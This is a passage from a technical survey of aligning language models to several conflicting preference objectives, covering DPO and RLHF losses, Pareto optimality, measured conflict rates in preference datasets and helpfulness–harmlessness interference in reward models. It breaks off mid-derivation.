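# Aligning language models to conflicting preference objectives: combining gradients, repairing preference data and shaping rewards

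## What are preference objectives, and how are models trained on several of them?

Preference alignment is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model towards the responses that people prefer. It follows two earlier stages. The model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, and developers then train it on examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. After these stages the model follows instructions but can still give unhelpful, dishonest or unsafe answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason for preference alignment.

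A preference objective, or objective, is one criterion for judging responses, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or brevity. Each objective has its own preference labels or its own scoring model. Methods for training on several objectives are mostly small extensions of the methods for one.

### Preference pairs and reward models

The training data consists of preference pairs, each with two responses to one prompt and a label marking which is better on a given objective. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), labellers saw a Reddit post with two summaries and were asked which was better. Their answers were noisy even with careful instructions. Labellers agreed with the researchers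 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

The Bradley–Terry model turns noisy choices into scores. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its reward, and that the chance of a labeller choosing $y_1$ over $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

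The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Because the probability depends only on the gap, adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change it, so a reward has no natural zero.

A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Stiennon and colleagues started from a fine-tuned language model, added a layer that outputs a single number, and trained it to minimise

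$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the response the labeller preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, $\phi$ stands for the network's parameters, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. The loss is small when the preferred response scores much higher than the other one.

### The reference model and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train the language model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy and the symbol $\pi_\theta$. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers do not let it chase the score without limit. The standard target is

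$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The second model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is the reference model, which stays fixed while the policy changes. It is usually the instruction-tuned model from the previous stage, though *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning can also serve. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. In practice, the algorithm estimates the divergence by averaging $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over responses sampled from the policy. If the policy has become 20 times as likely as the reference model to produce some response, this difference is $\log 20$, or about 3, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the response loses about 0.3 from its reward.

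According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, applied the penalty at every token to limit over-optimisation of the reward model.

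The gradient of this target is called the policy gradient. For each sampled response, the update raises the log-probability in proportion to the reward minus the penalty. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the usual algorithm, adds safeguards against overly large steps, but by Wang and colleagues' count it keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference, the reward model and a value model that predicts expected reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the value model and compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt.

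### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues began from the fact that the KL-regularised target has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high reward, more steeply when $\beta$ is small. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it cheaply, since it is a sum over every possible response. But the equation can run backwards, giving the reward in terms of the policy:

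$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Bradley–Terry needs only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that gap the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Putting the remaining expression into the reward-model loss gives a loss on the language model itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

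As before, $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the other response, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. Each log-ratio times $\beta$ acts as an implicit reward.

At the start of training the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Suppose that later, on one pair, the log-ratio of the preferred response has risen to 2 and that of the other has fallen to −3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards differ by 0.5, the model gives the labelled order a probability of 62%, and the loss is 0.47. The pair also has less effect on the parameters, because the gradient weights each pair by the probability the model gives to the wrong order, which has fallen here from 50% to 38%. Pairs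 that the model orders wrongly therefore get the largest weights.

DPO trains a model on a fixed dataset, without generating text during training. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it performed at least as well as RLHF with PPO.

### From one objective to several

A single overall label can't show that a response is good in one respect and bad in another. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to make methamphetamine. A detailed, accurate recipe would be helpful but also extremely harmful. The annotators therefore ranked responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

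Annotators can judge each objective separately or weigh them all and give one verdict. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) collected both kinds of label in *PKU-SafeRLHF*. They started from a model built on Llama 2. The version trained on separate labels won 87.4% of comparisons with the original on helpfulness and 94.0% on harmlessness, while the version trained on single verdicts won 84.3% and 88.6%. Some of the gain from separate labels may come from the training algorithm, because the team used a different one with them that treats safety as a constraint.

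With $n$ objectives, developers have either $n$ reward models $r_1,\dots,r_n$ or $n$ sets of preference labels. They also need a weight vector $w = (w_1,\dots,w_n)$, with no negative entries and a total of 1, to say how much each objective matters. The simplest way to combine the objectives is the weighted sum, which papers call linear scalarisation. In RLHF it replaces the single reward:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\, r_i(x,y)\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

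Suppose one response has a reward of 3 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, and a more guarded response has rewards of 1 and 2. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, the weighted sum is 2.0 for the first response and 1.2 for the second. With equal weights, the sums are 0.5 and 1.5, so the guarded response ranks higher. The ranking flips when the weight on helpfulness crosses two thirds.

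In DPO, the weighted sum applies to losses. Each objective $i$ has its own preferred and dispreferred response in a pair, which gives it a separate DPO loss $\mathcal{L}_i$, and training minimises $\sum_i w_i \mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this common baseline DPO loss weighting.

Weighting the losses gives the model a different target from weighting the rewards. Suppose labellers prefer response A to response B 95% of the time on helpfulness and 30% of the time on harmlessness, and both objectives have weight 0.5. Minimising the weighted loss on that pair drives the model's preference for A to the average of the two probabilities, 62.5%. Weighting the rewards instead averages the Bradley–Terry gaps (2.94 and −0.85), which gives 74%. The result is higher because a near-unanimous preference on one objective counts for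 more in a sum of rewards. Zhou and colleagues' own method, MODPO, is a variant of DPO that optimises the weighted reward.

### The datasets that recur

Much of the experimental work draws on a few public datasets:

- BeaverTails, from Peking University, has 361,903 pairs with separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness, on prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers. Annotators agreed on only 62% of the helpfulness rankings and 61% of the harmlessness ones.
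- PKU-SafeRLHF, its successor, has 44,600 prompts and 166,800 preference annotations, with 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity.
- HelpSteer, from NVIDIA, scores responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The original, *HelpSteer* (2023), has 37,000 samples; Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, released a cleaner set of 10,681 prompts with two responses each.
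- UltraFeedback, by Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, has 63,967 instructions with four responses each, which GPT-4 rather than people scored for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.
- Reddit TL;DR is the summary data of Stiennon and colleagues, with 64,832 human comparisons. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, make a second objective out of it, conciseness, by declaring the shorter summary the winner.

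Objectives with separate labels can still be strongly correlated. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between correctness and helpfulness is 0.94, so the two are nearly the same objective, while the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness is only 0.06.

### Pareto optimality, with a small picture

Different weights on the objectives produce different models, and there may be none that is best on every objective. Researchers compare them using terms from multi-objective optimisation. One model dominates another if it is no worse on any objective and better on at least one. A model is Pareto optimal if no attainable model dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of trade-offs that Pareto-optimal models achieve.

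For example, a chart might plot four models by helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical, both from 0 to 1. Model A is at (0.9, 0.1), B at (0.1, 0.9), C at (0.45, 0.45) and D at (0.4, 0.3). C dominates D because it is better on both measures. No model dominates A, B or C, so if training can produce only these four models, those three make up the front.

The same chart shows a weakness of the weighted sum. C always scores 0.45, while either A or B scores at least 0.5, so no choice of weights selects C, although it is Pareto optimal. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) states the general rule that where the front bends inward, a weighted sum finds only the endpoints. Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score, can reach the points in between, but gradient methods converge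 slowly because that maximum is not smooth. It is less clear how much this weakness matters for language models, because their outputs are random. A model that answered like A half the time and like B the other half would average 0.5 on both objectives and dominate C.

The true limit of what is attainable is unknown, because better data or a better algorithm could push the whole front outward. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) defines the front relative to a fixed training procedure. Researchers approximate it by training a model at each of several weightings and plotting the results. They often summarize the plot by its hypervolume, which for two objectives is the area between the plotted points and a chosen poor reference point. A larger hypervolume is better.

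Training cannot check Pareto optimality directly, because that would mean comparing a model with every other attainable one. It can check a local condition. A point is Pareto stationary (or Pareto critical) if some non-negative numbers $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1 satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \lambda_i \nabla \mathcal{L}_i(\theta) = 0$$

With two objectives, this means that the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or that at least one of them is zero. If they are $(3,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, then $\lambda = (0.25, 0.75)$ makes them cancel. To first order, any small step then either lowers one loss and raises the other or leaves both unchanged. Away from such points, there is a common descent direction, which is an update that lowers every loss to first order.

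Every Pareto-optimal point is Pareto stationary, but the converse requires further conditions. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Hu, Ho and Yu, 2026) states that a stationary point is Pareto optimal if all the losses are strictly convex. If the losses are convex but not strictly so, the guarantee is only that no other point improves every objective. The losses of a neural network are not convex in its parameters, so a stationary model may still be a poor one. Plain training on a weighted sum also ends at a Pareto-stationary point if it converges, because the gradient of the sum is zero there and the condition holds with $\lambda = w$.

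### Combining models, and where joint training can act

Some methods train on each objective separately. Rame and colleagues fine-tune one model per reward, all from the same starting point, then average the models' parameters in proportions that a user can choose afterwards. This takes one training run per reward, whereas weighted-sum training takes a new run for every trade-off. Averaging works because models fine-tuned from a shared starting point have parameters close enough that their averages also perform well; it fails for models trained from scratch. On summarisation, the resulting fronts nearly matched those from weighted-sum training. The area between the front and an ideal point, where smaller is better, was 0.367 for the merged models and 0.340 for weighted-sum training on news, and 1.176 and 1.186 respectively on Reddit posts.

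Models trained on single objectives can also be combined during text generation. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, choose each next token from a weighted combination of these models' predictions. With three equally weighted objectives, they report a 12.8% higher overall reward than a parameter-merging baseline. The method requires running every model for every token.

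Three kinds of method handle conflicts in joint training, where objectives may prefer different responses or have gradients that oppose each other. Reward-side methods change, normalise, weight or schedule the rewards before the algorithm computes a policy gradient. Gradient-combination rules keep the objectives' gradients separate and compute one update from them at each training step. Data methods change the preference pairs, which is consistent with Song's (2026) view in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* that optimisation algorithms alone do not determine the direction or quality of alignment.

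## What does it mean for two objectives to conflict, and how often do they?

Papers on multi-objective alignment use the word "conflict" for three different things. A preference pair is conflicting if two objectives rank its two responses in opposite orders, which concerns only those responses. A gradient conflict occurs when the objectives' gradients have a negative inner product at some point in training, so it depends on the model's current parameters. The third kind is a trade-off along the Pareto front, where improving one objective worsens the other, and this depends on all the models that training could reach. Removing the conflicting pairs from a dataset therefore may not remove the trade-off.

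### Opposite labels, opposed gradients and trade-offs

Suppose a user asks whether a painkiller is safe to take with alcohol, and a dataset contains two responses. One gives a dose without a warning, and the other refuses to answer. The first is labelled more helpful and the second more harmless, so the pair is conflicting. A third response that gave accurate advice with the warning would be more helpful and more harmless than either. The objectives therefore don't force a choice here, but the dataset lacks the better response.

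Gradients can also conflict where there is no trade-off. Take a model with two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and the losses

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \tfrac12 x^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_2 = \tfrac12 (x+y)^2$$

At the point $(1,-2)$ both losses equal 0.5. The gradients are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and their inner product is −1. A small step down the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_1$ alone, to $(0.9,-2)$, raises $\mathcal{L}_2$ from 0.5 to 0.605. Yet both losses are zero at $(0,0)$, and moving straight there, in the direction $(-1,2)$, steadily lowers both.

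Conversely, gradients can agree early in training even when the objectives conflict, so early agreement is no evidence that a trade-off won't appear later. With one parameter $\theta$ and losses $(\theta-1)^2$ and $(\theta-3)^2$, increasing $\theta$ from 0 at first improves both objectives, so their gradients agree. Once $\theta$ passes 1, increasing it further towards 3 improves the second objective but worsens the first.

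The size of a gradient conflict matters as well as its sign. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) measured the cosine similarity between the gradient of a user's fine-tuning task and the gradient of a loss that preserves the model's safety. The cosine was 0.02 when none of the user's data was harmful, −0.05 when a quarter of it was and −0.16 when all of it was. If two gradients have equal length and a cosine of −0.16, a small descent step along one of them raises the other loss by 16% of the amount it lowers its own. A small descent step along their sum still lowers both losses, as it does for any two gradients of equal length unless they point in exactly opposite directions.

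Helpfulness and harmlessness, the standard example of conflicting objectives, don't always oppose each other in parameter space. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) represents each objective as a direction to add to a model's parameters. The two directions had a moderate positive cosine similarity, and adding them in different proportions produced only mild trade-offs.

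### A single conflicting pair under DPO

On one conflicting pair, the gradients do point in exactly opposite directions. Let objective 1 prefer response $A$ and objective 2 prefer response $B$, and let $z$ be the gap between their implicit rewards:

$$z = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(B\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B\mid x)}$$

This gap is zero at the start of training and positive once the model has shifted towards $A$. The two DPO losses and their gradients are

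$$\mathcal{L}_1 = -\log\sigma(z), \qquad \mathcal{L}_2 = -\log\sigma(-z)$$

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_1 = -\sigma(-z)\,\nabla z, \qquad \nabla\mathcal{L}_2 = \sigma(z)\,\nabla z$$

Both gradients are multiples of the same vector, $\nabla z$, and the multipliers always have opposite signs. To first order, any step that raises $z$ improves objective 1 and worsens objective 2, and any step that lowers $z$ does the opposite, so no small step improves both. For this pair alone, every setting of the parameters is Pareto stationary, with weights $\lambda_1 = \sigma(z)$ and $\lambda_2 = \sigma(-z)$.

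The same structure holds for any number of objectives. In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) write each objective's gradient on a pair as $(\sigma(z) - Y)\nabla z$, where $Y$ is 1 if the objective prefers $A$ and 0 if it prefers $B$. The gradient is always a multiple of $\nabla z$, so the labels can change only its sign and length.

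A weighted sum of the two losses has a definite minimum. With weight $w$ on objective 1 and $1-w$ on objective 2, the derivative with respect to $z$ is $\sigma(z) - w$, so the minimum is at

$$\sigma(z) = w, \qquad z = \log\frac{w}{1-w}$$

With equal weights this gives $z = 0$, where training starts, so the pair has no initial effect on the model and only pulls it back if other pairs move it. With $w = 0.8$ the minimum is at $z = \log 4 \approx 1.39$. If $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio of $A$'s probability to $B$'s is then about a million times what it was under the reference model. (Such ratios are common for whole responses, whose probabilities are products over many tokens.) An agreeing pair has no such minimum, because both of its losses are $-\log\sigma(z)$, which keeps falling as $z$ grows.

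*Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is correct in its main point, that the two objectives pull the model in opposite directions on a conflicting pair, but it inexactly describes their losses as negatives of each other, $\mathcal{L}_1 = -\mathcal{L}_2$. Both losses are $\log 2$ at $z = 0$, and their sum is never below $2\log 2 \approx 1.39$. The exact relation is $\mathcal{L}_1 - \mathcal{L}_2 = -z$. If the losses were negatives, a weight of 0.8 on objective 1 would leave a total of $0.6\,\mathcal{L}_1$, and training would push $z$ up without limit, as if objective 2 did not exist. With the true losses, the weighted total is smallest at $z = \log 4 \approx 1.39$, so training stops pushing $z$ up there.

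Training batches usually mix conflicting and agreeing pairs. At the start of training, when every $z$ is zero, each pair contributes half of its $\nabla z$ to each gradient, with a sign set by the label. Take $\nabla z$ for every pair in the direction that objective 1 prefers. Let $a$ be the sum of these vectors over the agreeing pairs and $c$ the sum over the conflicting pairs. Up to a constant that depends on the batch size, the two objectives' gradients are

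$$g_1 = -\tfrac12(a + c), \qquad g_2 = -\tfrac12(a - c), \qquad g_1^\top g_2 = \tfrac14\big(\|a\|^2 - \|c\|^2\big)$$

So the batch has a gradient conflict exactly when the conflicting pairs add up to a longer vector than the agreeing pairs. This doesn't depend only on how many pairs of each kind there are, because a minority of conflicting pairs that push in a similar direction can outweigh a majority of agreeing pairs whose effects partly cancel. Even then, some step improves both objectives unless $a$ and $c$ are parallel. The gradient of the weighted loss is $-\tfrac12\big(a + (2w-1)c\big)$, so conflicting pairs contribute nothing at equal weights and count at 60% of full strength when $w = 0.8$.

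### Disagreement between objectives and disagreement between people

Labellers can also disagree about a single objective. If 80% of them find $A$ more helpful than $B$ and 20% find $B$ more helpful, the average DPO loss on that pair is $-0.8\log\sigma(z) - 0.2\log\sigma(-z)$. Two objectives that conflict on the pair, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, give the same loss, so training leads to the same model.

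The distinction still affects what developers should do. More careful labelling will help if labellers disagree because some misread a response, but not if one response is more useful and the other is safer. People may also agree on how helpful and how harmless each response is and still want different compromises. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, treat such differences in values as different weights on the same objectives and train a family of models to cover them.

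Labelling errors also pull the measured rate of conflict towards 50%. If every label had an independent chance of error, the agreement of just over 60% among the BeaverTails annotators would imply that each label is right about 74% of the time. Two objectives that never truly conflicted would then appear to conflict on about 38% of pairs. The errors are probably not independent, since the same annotators ranked responses on both objectives, but a conflict rate measured from noisy labels still needs a large allowance for error.

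### How often labels conflict

Most published conflict rates come from counting opposite labels in existing datasets. Li and colleagues did this for two datasets. In one, a 10,000-pair subset of PKU-SafeRLHF that they call BeaverTails, the helpfulness and harmlessness labels favored different responses in 53.83% of pairs. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) measured conflict without dataset labels. It took summaries of Reddit posts from a model that had not yet been trained on either objective and checked how often two reward models ranked a pair of summaries in the same order.

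| Data | Objectives | Source of the labels | Conflicting pairs | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF-10K | helpfulness, harmlessness | people | 53.83% | Li and colleagues |
| HelpSteer | three, four and five of its attributes | people | 11.86%, 15.89%, 17.94% | Li and colleagues |
| HelpSteer | helpfulness with correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | people | 2.7%, 6.7%, 20.2%, 22.6% | Tsoi and Dönmez |
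| HelpSteer | helpfulness, concision | people, with verbosity scores reversed | 77.4% | Tsoi and Dönmez |
| UltraFeedback | helpfulness with instruction-following, honesty, truthfulness | GPT-4 | 16.4%, 18.1%, 19.2% | Tsoi and Dönmez |
| Reddit TL;DR | quality, conciseness | people for quality; the shorter summary wins on conciseness | 60% | Chen and colleagues |
| Reddit TL;DR | summary quality, faithfulness | reward models | about 56% | *Which Preferences to Train On?* |

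Two unrelated objectives would disagree on about 50% of pairs, so Li and colleagues' figure of 53.83% for helpfulness and harmlessness is only slightly worse than chance, although they read it as a sign of strong conflict. Labelling noise may hide a stronger opposition. Under the independent-error assumption above, an observed rate of 54% would correspond to a true rate of about two thirds. On Reddit summaries, the rank correlation between the quality and faithfulness scores was −0.19, which is also a weak opposition.

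Unrelated objectives don't necessarily produce much of a trade-off. *Which Preferences to Train On?* describes two reward models that ranked responses almost independently of each other. The paper's training method produced nearly identical responses at every weighting of the two, and results from a baseline that trained a separate policy for each weighting varied only slightly.

The rates also depend on how researchers define the objectives. In HelpSteer, helpfulness conflicts with verbosity on 22.6% of pairs if longer answers count as better and on 77.4% if shorter ones do, even though the responses and human scores are the same. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found conflicts in 60% of 92,858 examples mostly because annotators often preferred the longer summary. Li and colleagues' conflict rates on HelpSteer are higher with five objectives than with three, partly because a pair counts as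 conflicting if any two objectives disagree, so adding an objective can create conflicts but not remove them.

Vu and colleagues found much higher rates of conflict among the pairs their method chose for labelling: 50–60% on PKU-SafeRLHF, 29–44% on UltraFeedback with four objectives, and 58–80% on HelpSteer with five. The HelpSteer range is several times Li and colleagues' 17.94%. The method favours pairs where an objective disagrees with the current model, and objectives often conflict on such pairs. Its labels also come from reward models, whose scores rarely tie, while HelpSteer's annotators gave whole-number scores from 0 to 4.

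Researchers disagree about what causes these conflicts. In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report explicit conflicts in nearly 30% of UltraFeedback samples, where the label on one aspect, such as honesty, contradicts the overall preference. They attribute these conflicts mainly to poor data quality, whereas Li and colleagues attribute conflicts to the objectives themselves. Poor data quality is a plausible explanation for UltraFeedback, since an honest answer should usually also be truthful. It is less plausible for cases like the methamphetamine recipe.

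### Whether the conflict rate predicts a trade-off

Tsoi and Dönmez tested whether the rate of conflicting pairs, measured before training, predicts which objectives a model can improve together. They paired helpfulness with each of seven other objectives and used Zhou and colleagues' MODPO to train models at several weightings of the two. A separate reward model scored the answers to 400 prompts. They also measured whether the reference model's more helpful answers tended to be better on the other objective.

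On HelpSteer, the predictions mostly held. Correctness and coherence rarely conflict with helpfulness, and training improved both objectives in each pair at every weight. With a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness, for example, the correctness score rose from 0.636 to 0.706 and the helpfulness score from 0.621 to 0.702. Complexity has a conflict rate of 20.2% with helpfulness, and the two improved together at two of the five weights. Concision has a conflict rate of 77.4% and traded off against helpfulness. No weight improved both when training kept the longer examples.

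The predictions failed on UltraFeedback. Its conflict rates are below 20%, and the reference model's scores on the paired objectives had correlations of 0.81 to 0.88. Yet every trained model scored worse than the reference on its second objective, which was honesty, instruction-following or truthfulness. The way the models generated text was probably the cause. Some models wrote answers of about 970 words on average, and more than 95% of their answers repeated a four-word sequence. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated new answers from the same models with a penalty on repetition, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15 and came closer to the predictions. The new answers differed in wording and content as well as length, so the test cannot show whether the answers improved or the reward model just gives repetitive text lower scores. Each model also came from a single training run. Still, an apparent trade-off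 in reward scores can come largely from how a model generates text.

Objectives can also interfere when no preference pairs conflict. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trains models on one objective after another. In one of its settings, there are no opposite labels and the two objectives' prompts overlap by only 0.86%. Any interference there must come from training on different kinds of prompt, which the conflict rate of zero does not measure.

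### What happens when conflicting pairs are added or removed

Li and colleagues drew subsets of equal size in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs were conflicting, trained models on each subset at a range of weights, and compared the resulting fronts. They used MODPO and DPO soups, which applies Rame and colleagues' parameter averaging to DPO models. The objectives were harmlessness and helpfulness in one dataset and correctness and verbosity in the other, HelpSteer. The base model was Alpaca-7B, and they repeated the DPO soups test on harmlessness and helpfulness with a fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B.

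The Pareto fronts fell as the share of conflicting pairs rose, in every combination tested. At 90% conflict, the front for DPO soups came close to the scores of the model before preference training. Harmlessness and helpfulness declined more than correctness and verbosity. LLaMA-2-7B scored higher than Alpaca-7B overall but showed the same decline.

Low-conflict data raised the fronts but also narrowed them, so changing the weights moved the model across a smaller range of trade-offs. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the filtered data is less varied. The DPO algebra gives a more direct reason. When the two objectives agree on a pair, their losses are identical, so the weights affect training only through conflicting pairs. In DPO soups with no conflicting pairs, both models train on the same labels and end up nearly identical, so averaging them gives nearly the same model at every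 weighting. MODPO can keep some spread because it also uses the size of the second objective's reward gap.

The experiment does not show that conflicting pairs are themselves harmful. The subsets are equal in size, so the 90% subset has a tenth as many agreeing pairs as the 0% subset. The decline could come from adding conflicting pairs or from losing agreeing ones, which give a clear training signal because one response is better on both objectives. The HelpSteer subsets were also small, since only 970 training pairs remained after filtering.

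Vu and colleagues obtained the opposite result in a different setting. Their method chooses which pairs to label and which objective to label them on, with a budget of 300 labels per round for six rounds. They compared it with a version that skipped conflicting pairs and spent the same budget on agreeing ones. Skipping the conflicting pairs lowered the average reward in all nine combinations of three models (3 to 9 billion parameters) and three datasets. The largest drops were on PKU-SafeRLHF, for Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.2-3B.

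Their explanation is that a model can never satisfy both objectives on a conflicting pair. Suppose one objective prefers $A$ with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. Whatever probability the model assigns to $A$, it is at least 0.3 away from one of them, so a label on that objective should still change the model. A pair on which the objectives agree stops contributing once the model has learned it. Each label on a conflicting pair therefore has an effect on its own, but the effects of two opposite labels can cancel if they have equal weight in training.

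The two results are compatible. Li and colleagues trained on pairs labeled for both objectives, so a conflicting pair entered training with both of its opposing labels. Vu and colleagues acquired each label separately, so a conflicting pair could enter training with only the more informative label. They also used a rule designed for conflicts to combine the objectives' gradients. Whether a conflicting pair helps or hurts seems to depend on how training uses it, which matters for proposals to drop such pairs or, as in Li and colleagues' method, to add new responses that beat both originals.

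### Tension inside reward models

Objectives can also conflict in the reward model, before any policy training. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied this with HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset with separate helpfulness and harmlessness parts. They trained 54 reward models: one on each part and one on both, for six base models (three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, up to 1.7 billion parameters) with three random seeds. Because the dataset keeps the two objectives' comparisons separate, any interference in the models trained on both parts comes from sharing parameters across examples rather than from opposite labels on the same pair.

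The mixed models were usually less accurate than the specialists on held-out comparisons from their own training distribution. The smallest SmolLM2 model reached 70.3% when trained on helpfulness, 70.6% on harmlessness and 64.4% on both. The largest reached 74.5%, 73.8% and 73.2%. The gap shrank from about six percentage points to one as the SmolLM2 models grew, which suggests that limited capacity causes part of the conflict. The GPT-2 models showed no such trend.

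Tanwar and Atanasova then tested the models on tasks from three reward-model benchmarks. They measured retention, defined as the share of items answered correctly by at least one specialist that the mixed model also got right. It averaged 0.567 on helpfulness tasks and 0.6225 on harmlessness tasks. Retention was as high as 0.96 on ordinary instruction-following and fell to about 0.24 on adversarial tasks, where the worse response is superficially helpful.

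These averages understate the mixed model's performance, because retention compares it with two specialists together and credits them whenever either is right. The specialists often fail in opposite directions. XSTest checks whether a model can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones that only sound dangerous. On this test, the harmlessness specialist was right on 98.7% of prompts that call for a refusal but only 5.8% of those that call for an answer, while the helpfulness specialist scored 11.5% and 91.4%. The mixed model was far better balanced, at 86.1% and 63.9%. But on a set of dangerous requests, the mixed model preferred the refusal only 41.6% of the time, compared with 95.8% for the harmlessness specialist.

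To find the source of the interference, Tanwar and Atanasova picked out the most active 10% of neurons in each specialist. The two specialists' sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for randomly chosen neurons with the same distribution across layers. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed model cut its accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons specific to one objective lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

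To test whether shared neurons simply carry information that both objectives need, the researchers copied these neurons' activations from each specialist into the mixed model and recorded whether the two copies moved the mixed model's accuracy in the same direction (+1) or in opposite directions (−1). On harmlessness tasks, the average was −0.5 for shared neurons and 0.375 for random neurons, so the specialists use the shared neurons in incompatible ways. On helpfulness tasks, the averages were −0.039 and 0.088, a difference too small to support much of a conclusion.

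## What can be done with the reward signal before policy optimisation?

The simplest reward-side method is the weighted sum, $s(x,y)=\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)$. It assumes the rewards are on comparable scales, because multiplying a reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying its weight by ten. Training raises the average of $s$, but individual rewards can still fall.

### How one objective can fall while the total rises

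Suppose a model gives one of two answers to a maths problem, each half the time. The long answer earns 0.7 for accuracy and 0 for conciseness, and the short one earns 0.4 and 1. With equal weights their totals are 0.35 and 0.70, so training shifts probability to the short answer. The average total rises from 0.525 towards 0.70, while average accuracy falls from 0.55 towards 0.40. Accuracy would need a weight above 0.77 for training to favour the long answer.

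Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a general rule for such cases. They consider a training step that multiplies each response's probability by $\exp(\eta s)$ and rescales, where $\eta$ is the step size. This is the same tilt as in the derivation of DPO, with the current policy as the reference model. For a small step, the average reward on objective $m$ changes by

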